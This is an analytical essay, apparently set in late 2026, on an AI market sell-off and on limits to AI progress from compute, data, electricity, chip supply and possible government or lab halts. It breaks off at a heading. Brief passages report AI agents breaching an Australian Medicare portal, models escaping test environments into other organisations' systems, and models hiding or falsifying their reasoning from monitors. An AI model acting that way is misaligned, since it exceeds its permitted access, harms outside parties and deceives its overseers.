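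On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology shares, fell 5.5%. Reuters reported worries about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data center construction. Six days later Jensen Huang resigned as head of NVIDIA, after reports of a relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence asset. DeepLearning.AI's *Jensen Huang's Nvidia legacy, Claude Fable 5.2 and Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that NVIDIA then promised more "disciplined" investment, which suggested it might stop rescuing AI companies short of money. The following week the Nasdaq fell 10%, its worst week since the pandemic (Baker 2026, in *On the Money*).

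Anthropic listed on the stock market in the middle of that week. On 19 November it raised about $81 billion, the most any company has raised in an initial public offering, at a price that valued it at roughly $1.5 trillion. The shares rose 17% on the first day and fell below the offer price within a week. Fortune reported that by 4 December they were about 45% above the offer price.

The wider market also recovered some of its losses. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI #196* that President Trump intervened to have Huang reinstated. After another fall on 4 December, the Nasdaq was close to its 5 November level, about 12% below its October record.

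In Bank of America's November survey of 169 fund managers, the share who said companies were investing too much exceeded the share who said they were investing too little by a record 38 percentage points (Stringham (2026), in *Investor skepticism won’t end the AI era. It will fix it*). 52% expected at least one of the largest data center operators to announce a spending cut within six months (John (2026), in *Investors slashed tech exposure allocations by most since 2006*).

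Only 3% of the fund managers predicted a recession, and those holding more technology shares than their benchmark still outnumbered those holding less. But when asked where a credit crisis was most likely to start, their most common answer was the bonds of the big data center operators (*Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026)).

### The case that a bust is under way

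Gary Marcus has warned since August 2023 that generative AI might fail financially. In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (Marcus, 2026), he argues that the laboratories use such similar methods and data that none can keep a technical lead for long, so they compete on price and have little left after paying for training. He counts only one profitable quarter among companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and CoreWeave, and attributes it partly to subsidies from Elon Musk. In *Game over, man?* (Marcus, 2026), he adds that NVIDIA can't keep selling ever more chips to customers who don't profit from them.

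Baker argues that AI is too cheap to support companies worth trillions of dollars. He estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic need at least $1 trillion a year in revenue to break even, while Chinese developers give away models that can do most of what customers want. Falling prices support part of this argument. Genewein and colleagues report Epoch AI's estimate that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a company selling the same level of ability would have to sell about 13 times as much each year to keep its revenue constant.

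However, Baker also claims that almost nobody has any use for frontier models, which is hard to reconcile with how much customers pay for them. In October, Alphabet and Microsoft both reported strong growth in their cloud businesses (Miller, 2026, *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars*). Some of that growth comes from laboratories spending investors' money, so it overstates demand from ordinary customers, but a technology without users wouldn't produce it. The trillion-dollar figure is also easier to defend for the whole industry than for two companies. If the four technology giants kept spending $730 billion a year on equipment that wears out, someone would eventually have to earn at least that much from it, but the giants use much of the equipment for their own products and for customers other than those two companies.

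Investors have treated strong and weak companies differently. *The AI Bubble* (Baker, 2026) reports that by 23 November, Oracle's shares had lost 48% since the start of the year and CoreWeave's 45%. Oracle has no other business profitable enough to pay for its data centers, and its bonds had junk-level yields. Google's shares fell 10% in one week, but the company could cancel data centers and remain very profitable. Baker had expected the largest companies to escape serious harm for this reason, but admitted that Google's fall undermined that expectation.

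Both writers' arguments are now partly out of date. On 13 November Marcus thought Anthropic would be lucky to be valued at $1.5 trillion. It reached that valuation, and the sale he thought was in jeopardy became the largest on record. Both writers also expected NVIDIA to become more cautious under Huang's successor. Huang's return weakens that argument, but NVIDIA may still become more cautious because regulators and shareholders are now examining its deals closely. The autumn's events are strong evidence that investors overpaid for some companies and that several heavy borrowers are in trouble, but weaker evidence that funding for the leading laboratories is running out.

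### Money that moves without leaving

David Cahn, a partner at the investment firm Sequoia Capital, agrees that data center spending has become unsustainable but thinks the technology has never been stronger. In *Hope Amidst the AI Carnage* (Cahn, 2026), he argues that investors confused AI with the construction boom around it. His evidence includes AI systems that design chips and circuit boards and help with battery research, and start-ups whose products improve as soon as they switch to a new model. Much of this evidence is selective because it comes from demonstrations and companies that Cahn sees as an investor. But the autumn's proofs and test scores, which don't depend on any investor's judgment, also show that AI kept improving while market prices fell.

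Cahn is more pessimistic about small companies. When money became scarce in 2022, software firms cut staff until their income covered their costs. AI start-ups employ few people and spend almost everything on computing, so they can't cut costs much without switching off their product. Cahn expects many of these start-ups to sell shares at much lower valuations or go bankrupt, and notes that many venture funds have already spent their 2026 budgets.

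Huxiu examines what happened after earlier waves of enthusiasm within AI, using 1,742 funding rounds and share valuations grouped by type of company. In 14 of the 84 year-to-year comparisons it could make, funding for a type of company fell by more than half. Funding for business automation, for instance, fell 86% after 2021. But private investment in AI as a whole fell only 28% between 2021 and 2023, and by 2025 it was 2.4 times its 2021 level. The study concludes that money usually moves to another part of AI, and that it left the field altogether only in the late 1980s.

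Funding for a field can also recover after a fall. Self-driving companies raised $11.1 billion in 2021, $1.7 billion in 2023 and $18.7 billion in the first eleven months of 2026. Waymo alone raised 68% of the total from 2024 onward, so the recovery did little for most of the companies that had lost funding.

This history may not be a good guide to the next fall in investment. In 2021 AI received 35% of American venture capital, and investors who gave up on one kind of AI company soon had language models to turn to. In 2026 AI received 83%, and most of the money depended on the same models and chips. If investors lost confidence in those, they would have few other AI ventures to move to. The study's record of private investment also covers mostly start-ups, while much of the current boom is funded by large companies' profits and by debt, and lenders who need to be repaid next year can't wait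 for a promising new idea to emerge.

### What slower spending would do to capabilities

Existing chips would keep working after a crash, so the main effect on research would be to slow or stop growth in the supply of compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how this would affect METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time.

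Their reasoning has three steps:

1. The time horizon depends on effective compute, and therefore on both training compute and algorithms.
2. Researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, which also need compute. If compute for experiments grows more slowly, so does the quality of the algorithms.
3. From 2019 to 2025, compute and the time horizon both grew at steady exponential rates. If the relationship between them holds, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

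In terms of doubling times,

new doubling time = old doubling time × (old compute growth / new compute growth)

where growth means the number of times compute doubles in a year. Take a crash in which spending stops growing but doesn't fall. At the rates Genewein and colleagues give for spending and hardware, the compute bought each year has grown 3.75-fold annually (2.5 × 1.5), or 1.9 doublings. Without growth in spending, only the improvement in hardware would remain, which is 0.58 doublings. Growth would be less than a third as fast, and a time horizon that now doubles every four months would double every 13.

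| Time horizon | If the trend continues | If spending stops growing |
|---|---|---|
| A working week (40 hours) | November 2026 | November 2026 |
| A working month (170 hours) | Mid-2027 | Early 2029 |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | Autumn 2028 | Around the end of 2032 |

The delay is about a year and a half for tasks that take a month, and more than four years for tasks that take a year. Harder goals are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them happens at the slower rate. A one-third drop in spending over a year would cancel out that year's improvement in hardware. If compute then stayed at that level, the formula implies that progress would gradually slow toward a stop.

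Whitfill and colleagues model a milder case, based on OpenAI's own 2025 plans, in which compute grows at about its past rate until roughly 2028 and then slows. Models reach one-month tasks in 2033 instead of 2029, and reach 80% reliability on them seven years later than they would without the slowdown. Those dates are too pessimistic because the time horizon has since grown faster than the trend they used, but a slowdown would still delay harder goals more.

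The paper tests part of the theory on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family differ in size but use the same algorithms. Within each family, the time horizon rose with training compute roughly as the theory requires, although the gains seemed to shrink for the largest models. If they do shrink, the delays would be longer than the basic formula implies.

The formula could also exaggerate the delay. It assumes that progress in algorithms is limited by compute, not by the number or skill of researchers, so it rules out AI researchers speeding up progress on a fixed supply of chips. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed human researchers to matter too, halving compute growth still slowed progress by 45%, compared with 50% before. But the formula can't easily explain the recent speed-up at Anthropic, which METR doesn't attribute to faster growth in training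 compute. If AI's help with research was the reason, progress now depends less on new chips than when Whitfill and colleagues collected their data.

A crash would probably also lower the price of compute. If CoreWeave failed, its creditors would probably rent out or sell its chips, and if the price halved, a laboratory with half its former budget could buy as much computing as before. But a laboratory short of money might move chips from research to serving paying customers. That would keep the company in business, but it would slow progress more than the laboratory's total spending would lead one to expect.

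People could keep using AI with far less new investment, because the cost of running a given task would keep falling. It would fall more slowly than prices have, since part of the drop in prices came from competition between suppliers. If some suppliers are now selling below cost, prices could rise for a while after a crash, until better chips and software brought them down again.

### Railways, fiber and chips

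In earlier investment busts, shareholders lost heavily, but the technology they had funded stayed in use. British railway shares lost about two-thirds of their value between 1845 and 1850. Companies still finished many of the lines they had started, and the network roughly tripled in length between 1843 and 1850. The Nasdaq fell 78% between March 2000 and October 2002 and didn't regain its peak until 2015, but the number of people online kept rising. Telecommunications companies had buried far more optical fiber than anyone needed. Much of it lay unused for years, then carried cheap internet traffic for companies that hadn't paid to install it.

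AI chips left over from a crash would stay useful for less time than fiber or well-maintained track, which last for decades. Companies usually write off the chips over five or six years. If a dollar buys 1.5 times as much compute each year, a new chip after five years does about 7.6 times as much work for the same money. A laboratory that bought up cheap chips after a crash would benefit from the bargain for only two or three years. The buildings, cooling equipment and power connections would last longer, and the published research and the weights of open models wouldn't wear out at all.

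The comparison with railways also shows that use can continue while progress slows. After the railway bust, passengers kept traveling on existing lines, but new ones opened much more slowly. Frontier research is more like building the lines. After a crash, customers could keep using today's models for years while a lack of money delayed the next generation. That would be a setback in progress even if AI kept spreading as fast as before.

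### Telling a correction from a winter

The spending cut that many fund managers expect would not by itself show that an AI winter had begun. If the four largest companies spent a third less than in 2026, they would still spend about $490 billion a year, nearly twice what they spent in 2024. A one-year cut would look like a correction, but cuts two or three years in a row by companies with plenty of cash would suggest that they no longer expected the spending to pay off.

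Credit markets may give an earlier warning. So far, the borrowers paying the highest interest rates have mostly been weak ones such as CoreWeave and Oracle. If Microsoft or Google also had to pay much more to borrow for data centers than for other purposes, lenders would be doubting AI itself and not just particular companies. Bankruptcies among neoclouds would be harder to interpret, because their significance would depend on how quickly new customers rented the chips. If the chips sat idle even at low rents, that would mean demand had been weaker than it looked.

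A laboratory's revenue can fall because customers have left or because prices have dropped, and only the first would be a sign of an AI winter. If the amount of paid work done by AI kept growing while revenue fell, the industry would struggle to make a profit, but the technology would still be spreading. If paid use fell even as prices dropped, customers would be deciding that AI wasn't worth even the lower price.

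Interest among researchers and students would be the slowest sign to appear but probably the clearest. Huxiu notes that attendance at the AAAI conference fell from 5,334 in 1986 to 1,379 in 1993 as people and money left the field. In a correction, researchers who lost their jobs at failed start-ups would mostly find other jobs in AI, and the leading laboratories would keep training larger models. If students began choosing other subjects and experienced researchers moved to other industries, replacing them would take years even if investors came back.

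## Whether data, chips or electricity will run short

Bigger training runs need more data, chips and electricity. Even if investors keep paying, producing more of each takes time.

### How much text is left

In *Will We Run Out of Data?* (2024), Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that the public internet holds the equivalent of about 300 trillion tokens of human text good enough for training, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The figure leaves out poor-quality pages and counts the rest more than once, because training on the same text up to about four times works nearly as well as training on new text. They expected training sets to reach this size between 2026 and 2032. In a 2022 version, they had expected good text to run out by 2026, before researchers found that carefully filtered web pages work about as well as books.

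The leading American laboratories don't publish the size of their training sets, so outsiders can only estimate how soon text will run short. Alibaba's Qwen3, from April 2025, has one of the largest disclosed training sets, with 36 trillion tokens, some of them written by earlier models. Training compute has grown about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI. If developers split that growth evenly between model size and data, they need 2.2 times as much text each year, and starting from Qwen3's total they would reach 300 trillion tokens around the end of 2027. If the true stock is only 100 trillion, they would have reached it in the middle of 2026. AI progress this year showed no obvious sign of a shortage, but much of it probably came from reinforcement learning, which needs little human text.

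Pictures and video could add to the supply of training data. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) estimates that they would allow training runs about ten times larger than text alone would. It is unclear how much such data would improve a model's reasoning.

### Training on a model's own output

Models can write any amount of new text, but training on it carelessly makes them worse. Suppose one page in 1,000 mentions a certain rare disease, and each new model trains only on 1,000 pages written by the previous one. There is a 37% chance that none of those pages mentions the disease. If that happens, neither the new model nor any later one learns of it. Rare facts disappear first, and the text becomes more uniform with each generation.

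Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data* (2024) that language models can deteriorate when trained on the output of earlier models. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new model on the previous one's output. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors. When they kept 10% of the original articles in each round, the damage was minor.

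Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues explained why keeping the old data helps in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024). In a simple statistical model, let e be the error after one generation. If each generation's output replaces the earlier data, the error after n generations is

n × e

but if it is added to the earlier data, the error is

e × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

which never exceeds 1.65e. After ten generations the error is 10e in the first case and 1.55e in the second. Experiments with small language models showed the same pattern. The second case is closer to reality, since developers don't delete their old human text when they add something new.

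Neither experiment checked the generated text for mistakes. Developers can filter out mistakes by keeping only programs that pass automatic tests, as in reinforcement learning, or actions that succeed in a simulation. Genewein and colleagues think such self-generated experience may overcome a data shortage fairly smoothly.

Epoch AI calculated that producing good enough synthetic data might take about as much compute as training the model on it, which would double the total. When compute grows fivefold a year, doubling it takes about five months of growth, so a shortage of text would modestly increase demand for chips. The calculation is speculative, and human text may be harder to replace in fields without checkable answers, such as management or philosophy.

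### Chips and memory

Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents, after a chip NVIDIA introduced in 2022. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which means it doubles every nine months. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before NVIDIA's next generation of chips.

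Advanced packaging, rather than production of the processor itself, was the main bottleneck in making AI chips in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*. In this step, a factory mounts stacks of very fast memory beside the processor on a thin layer of silicon carrying thousands of tiny wires. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% to 63% of spending on AI chip components between early 2024 and late 2025.

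In 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and fast memory, but only about 12% of its most advanced processor manufacturing (Epoch AI). They could therefore get more processors by outbidding phone makers, but more packaging and memory can come only from new factories. In 2024 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC planned to expand its packaging capacity by 60% a year. With each new chip about 44% faster than one from a year before, that expansion would increase computing power 2.3-fold a year, close to the 2.5-fold growth that followed.

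Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated in May that demand for tokens from AI models was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them was growing 3.4-fold. The demand figure is rough because it relies on totals from Google and others that mix large models with small ones. But customers noticed a shortage. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* describes Anthropic tightening usage limits at peak hours and OpenAI starting to close its video service, Sora, as use of its coding assistant surged.

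The leading laboratories' computing power has so far grown faster than the chip industry's output because they have taken a larger share of it. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, while the world's tripled in 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts OpenAI and Anthropic together at 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. The leading laboratories can keep increasing their share for a few years, but not indefinitely.

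### Export rules and Chinese laboratories

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. About 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including Chinese-made chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. A large Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, the biggest American site.

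A sevenfold gap in compute equals about a year and a half of growth at the leading American laboratories. Chinese models have generally trailed by less than that, so Chinese developers must be making up some of the difference. They have written more efficient software, trained on the outputs of American models and rented chips in other countries. In November 2026 a new US rule began to require licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times article *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* cites unnamed sources who say the Chinese laboratory Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to these data centers.

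The rules may matter less over time if Chinese factories catch up. But they can take effect quickly, because a laboratory that rents its chips can lose them when a license is refused.

### Electricity

Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2, the SpaceX data center in Memphis, can supply 1,246 megawatts to its computers (Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*). The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Until 27 November, Epoch's estimate for Colossus 2 was 946 megawatts, which placed it second to a site in Indiana that Amazon built for Anthropic, at 1,037 megawatts (Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, 2026). Epoch bases these estimates partly on counts of cooling fans in satellite pictures, and about one in five is wrong by a factor of more than 1.4.

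Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the capacity of the largest AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The American grid can't expand at that rate. In 2024, a new transmission line typically took about ten years, a new power plant waited an average of five years for a grid connection, and a large transformer could take two years to arrive.

Developers get around the delays by generating their own power. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) describes how xAI installed gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi, possibly because approval was faster there. Workers began clearing the land in February 2025, the first group of chips was running by October, and the site reached 946 megawatts in June 2026. Generating power on site costs more than buying it from the grid, but developers can afford it because power is a smaller expense than the chips. Epoch estimated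 in 2024 that power would add about 40% to the cost of the chips by 2030. Getting the turbines is a bigger difficulty, because demand is high and by 2025 manufacturers had years of orders to fill.

### Epoch's 2030 projection, two years on

In August 2024 the largest training runs used about 5 × 10^25 arithmetic operations. Epoch AI asked whether they could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030, and estimated how large a run the supplies of data, chips and electricity would each allow by then.

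| Limit | Largest run possible by 2030, compared with GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Electricity | 1,000 to 100,000 times |
| Chips | 5,000 to 250,000 times |
| Data | 3,000 to 10 million times |
| Delays in signals between chips | 150,000 to 5 million times |

Taking the limits together, Epoch concluded that a training run 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's was likely feasible, just enough for the trend to continue. It expected electricity to be the first constraint and chips the second.

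Growth since then has mostly been faster than projected. The largest training run in Epoch AI's summary of its findings, for Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about 5 × 10^26 operations. That was ten times the 2024 record after less than a year. If runs grew fourfold a year from there, they would reach 10,000 times GPT-4 around the end of 2029. Data centers are also ahead of schedule. In 2024, single sites of 2 to 5 gigawatts seemed feasible by 2030. Microsoft and Meta are now building sites of more than 2 gigawatts that Epoch expects to be finished in 2028.

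However, nobody outside the laboratories knows the size of the largest training runs of 2026, and companies now use much of their compute to serve customers and run experiments. A later report, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, still forecasts that growth will continue through 2030, but lists shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons it might not.

### Which limit comes first

A rough projection shows when the shortages would begin to matter. At the end of 2025 the world had about 16 million H100-equivalents in operation, and OpenAI needed about 1.1 kilowatts for each of its own. Suppose that

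- the world total grows 2.5-fold a year, the current pace of chip sales;
- chips do 1.28 times as much work per watt each year, their average improvement since 2010;
- 72% of them are in the United States;
- OpenAI and Anthropic, which had about 2.7 million between them, keep growing fourfold.

| End of year | World AI compute (H100-equivalents) | US power for AI | Added during the year | OpenAI and Anthropic's share of compute |
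|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 16 million | 13 GW | – | 17% |
| 2026 | 40 million | 25 GW | 12 GW | 27% |
| 2027 | 100 million | 49 GW | 24 GW | 43% |
| 2028 | 250 million | 96 GW | 47 GW | 69% |
| 2029 | 625 million | 188 GW | 92 GW | More than 100% |

Electricity is likely to become a serious limit in 2028. During its last major boom in gas plant construction, from 2000 to 2010, the United States added about 25 gigawatts of gas power a year. AI alone would need that much in 2027 and nearly twice as much in 2028. Chips would become a limit later, when the two laboratories, growing fourfold a year, would need more computing power than the world has. Text might run out first, around the end of 2027, but developers can partly replace it by spending more on compute.

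Chips could easily run short before electricity instead if, for example, companies built more data centers in the Gulf states or quickly added solar power and batteries. The projection also assumes that someone will pay for the expansion. At Colossus 2's cost per unit of computing power, the chips and buildings added in 2028 would cost nearly $3 trillion, even if computing became 30% more cost-effective each year.

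None of these limits would stop progress suddenly. If the United States could add only 25 gigawatts a year for AI after 2027, its AI compute would still grow about 1.9-fold in 2028 and 1.7-fold in 2029, partly because chips would be more efficient. If the leading laboratories could grow only as fast as the chip supply, the formula that Whitfill and colleagues used for a spending slowdown implies that time horizons would double about every six months instead of every four.

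*Slowdown After 2028*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, so repeating the scaling since ChatGPT would take 20 to 25 years instead of about six. It concludes that human-level AI could then be decades away if models haven't reached it by 2030 and if training them to reason only brings out abilities they already had. This year's proofs of long-standing conjectures make the second condition less likely.

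### A conflict over Taiwan

A war or blockade could cut off the supply of chips within days. TSMC has the vast majority of the world's capacity for making the most advanced processors, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, and most of its factories are in Taiwan. The island imports nearly all its fuel and stores only about two weeks' supply of natural gas, which generates close to half its electricity. A blockade could therefore shut the factories without damaging them. Earthquakes are a much smaller danger. Taiwan's strongest in 25 years struck in April 2024, and TSMC had more than 70% of its equipment working again within ten hours.

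Existing chips would keep running if production stopped, but AI depends unusually heavily on new ones. When total computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, three-fifths of it is less than a year old. If production had stopped at the end of 2026, the world would have at most 40 million H100-equivalents a year later instead of 100 million. Even if OpenAI and Anthropic obtained all 40 million, their computing power would grow less than it normally does in a year.

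Nobody can give a reliable probability for such a conflict. Sarma and colleagues cite Taiwan as an example of a danger that governments should plan for in detail even if they think it unlikely. Samsung and Intel could make some of the missing processors, but designers would first have to adapt their chips to different factories. TSMC also has a site in Arizona, but in 2025 the AI chips made there still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. That site took more than four years to go from announcement to full production, so a conflict that destroyed the Taiwanese factories would probably hold back AI for several years.

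## Whether governments, the public or the laboratories will call a halt

A developer with enough chips and electricity still needs permission to use them. Towns can refuse to host data centers, a national government can restrict AI by law, several governments can agree on limits, and laboratories can hold back their own models. People tried or proposed all four in 2026, while frontier models kept improving.

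### Halting release and halting research

Only a halt to research stops progress, because better models come from training runs and experiments. A halt to public release keeps a model from customers but lets that work continue.

In June 2026 the US government banned Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models for about two weeks because it feared that users could get around the models' safeguards against cyberattacks. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) notes that officials had to use export control law because the country had no AI-specific safety laws. Taking a product off the market doesn't stop its developer from training the next one. It might help research for a while, since chips that no longer serve customers can run experiments. A long ban would hurt research by cutting off the revenue that pays for it.

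Restricting research on one model may simply move the work to others, as happened when OpenAI limited experiments on Astra in August.

### Votes against data centers

On 3 November, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centers, according to CNBC figures quoted by Political Wire (*Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, 2026). Data centers lost 40 of the votes (Stanciuc, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*, 2026). Voters' concerns included electricity costs, land use and local control (Betz, *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, 2026), as well as pollution (Mahoney, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, 2026).

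The result is less decisive than it looks. Measures like these reach the ballot where opponents are already organized, and a developer can usually try another of the more than 19,000 cities and towns in the United States. Linford (2026), in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles*, reports that the power company Duke Energy also kept its $103 billion building plan after the election.

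State governments are harder to avoid. In Texas, Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa had called for a moratorium on data centers until the legislature could pass restrictions, and Senator-elect James Talarico wants to end a sales tax exemption projected to cost about $3.3 billion (Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*). The moratorium would matter much more than ending the exemption, because even if $3.3 billion were the cost for a single year, it would be less than half a percent of what the four largest technology companies expect to spend on equipment and buildings in 2026.

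If local opposition delayed every project by six months, computing power would arrive six months late but then grow as fast as before. Senator Bernie Sanders and some newly elected Democrats want a national moratorium on new data centers, which would lower the growth rate. Companies could still put better chips into existing buildings, but with a fixed power supply, American AI compute would grow by only about 28% a year, instead of 2.5-fold.

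### Public opinion and national law

In a poll of 2,140 US adults in late September, 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. Those who said "too fast" included 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans (Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly less than half said the same about competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

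These answers show that a slowdown could be popular, but someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may still not want it to stop. Neither party has a clear advantage on the issue. In the same poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well.

President Trump opposes a slowdown mainly because he thinks China would benefit. He has called the industry's warnings a "hoax". His term lasts until January 2029, and Congress needs a two-thirds majority in both houses to override a veto, so a national law that halted research before then would almost certainly need his support. The June ban shows that his administration will act quickly against a particular model when it sees a security risk.

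### How incidents changed policy

In June an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) describes plans for tougher rules. Anthropic had also reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organizations' systems without permission. Meta also disclosed a testing incident.

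In the United States, Trump and the heads of six companies responded to this run of incidents by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the other three layers.

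The accord had no deadlines until early December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form the internal teams, hire auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a first board review by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

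The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as formalizing self-regulation. The accord puts no limit on what a company may train. An auditor might find a problem serious enough to persuade a company to stop, but the company would still make the decision.

A request from the US National Security Agency (NSA) came closer to a halt in research. In early December The New York Times reported that the agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the NSA. The companies had told the government about weaknesses their models had found. In a joint statement on 5 December they did not announce a pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from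 helping to develop new attacks. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because other countries and laboratories could make the same discoveries. Even if the companies had agreed to the request, they could have continued to build more capable models, because it covered only cryptography research.

### An agreement between countries

In September Amodei called for common safety standards among democracies and negotiations with China. No agreement to limit AI development has followed. Governments have struggled even with the narrower question of autonomous weapons, which they have discussed at the United Nations for more than a decade. In November a group of states led by the United States and Russia moved to block a mandate for binding rules, according to Linford.

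Any agreement would also need a limit that outsiders could check. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity is e raised to the power of the model's loss, so Chinchilla, with a loss of 1.94, has a perplexity of about 7. This means its predictions are as uncertain as a choice among seven equally likely tokens. Ten times as much training compute would lower the perplexity to about 6.4.

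A limit on perplexity would restrain pretraining no matter how a developer achieved its gains, but it could miss abilities that come from reinforcement learning. A limit on compute would be easier to check, because the largest data centers are visible in satellite pictures. But it would have to tighten every year, because at the usual rate of algorithmic progress, a laboratory that stayed under a fixed limit for two years could then train a model that would have needed nine times as much compute at the start.

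### Laboratories that hold back

In July, 1,134 employees of AI laboratories signed a letter asking the US government to develop ways to pace AI progress. In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that laboratories should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed. Amodei also asked for an exemption from antitrust law, since competitors that agree to hold back a product may be breaking it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*).

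Critics doubted the companies' motives. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said that Amodei's proposal looked like an attempt to burden newer rivals with rules, and that any company afraid of its own models was free to slow down alone. Karpf (2026) agrees in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that a commercial race is dangerous but objects to letting the company that is winning decide the pace.

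By late November, the concern had spread to unreleased models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, who said many employees no longer believe their companies' strongest models can be released safely. The models had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and some hid their reasoning or wrote misleading versions of it for the people monitoring them. Some staff think researchers can fix these problems, while others want to stop training new models.

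One option under discussion is to keep future frontier models inside the companies. That would protect the public from misuse, but the models could still speed up AI research, and fewer outsiders would know what they could do. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company had delayed pretraining of a recent model to improve security. This delay is a small example of a halt to research. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases.

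So far there is little outward sign of a slowdown. In October, a month after Amodei's essay, METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. OpenAI and Google both released new models in November. Amodei had warned that progress would still seem fast, and outsiders can't tell how much faster it would otherwise have been.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) has since proposed principles for legislation. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), they include giving outside evaluators the same access as employees and setting a speed limit to prevent full recursive improvement. The speed limit would apply to research itself, so it would affect progress far more than anything in the White House accord.

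### Why a halt might be short, and what could prolong it

A laboratory that is four months ahead of its competitors can pause for about four months before it loses its lead. The same is true of countries, which is why Trump's argument about China persuades many people who don't share his confidence about safety. Laboratories are also under financial pressure not to pause. Altman postponed OpenAI's stock market listing until the company could "make confident safety decisions", but it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time. Anthropic's new shareholders have paid a price based on expectations of rapid growth.

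Open models limit what a halt can achieve, because nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. But open models might improve more slowly if the leading laboratories stopped, because some Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models and would have no better ones to learn from.

A serious accident could overcome much of this resistance. Most Americans already think AI is moving too fast, and governments would need to restrain only a few companies that depend on a few chip suppliers. The 2026 incidents embarrassed the companies but did little direct harm. If an AI agent shut down hospitals for a week, politicians who now worry about falling behind China would face much stronger pressure to act. They would probably start by restricting the release of the model involved, as in June. Research would stop only if they blamed the way companies develop AI and not just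 one product.

### The recombinant DNA pause

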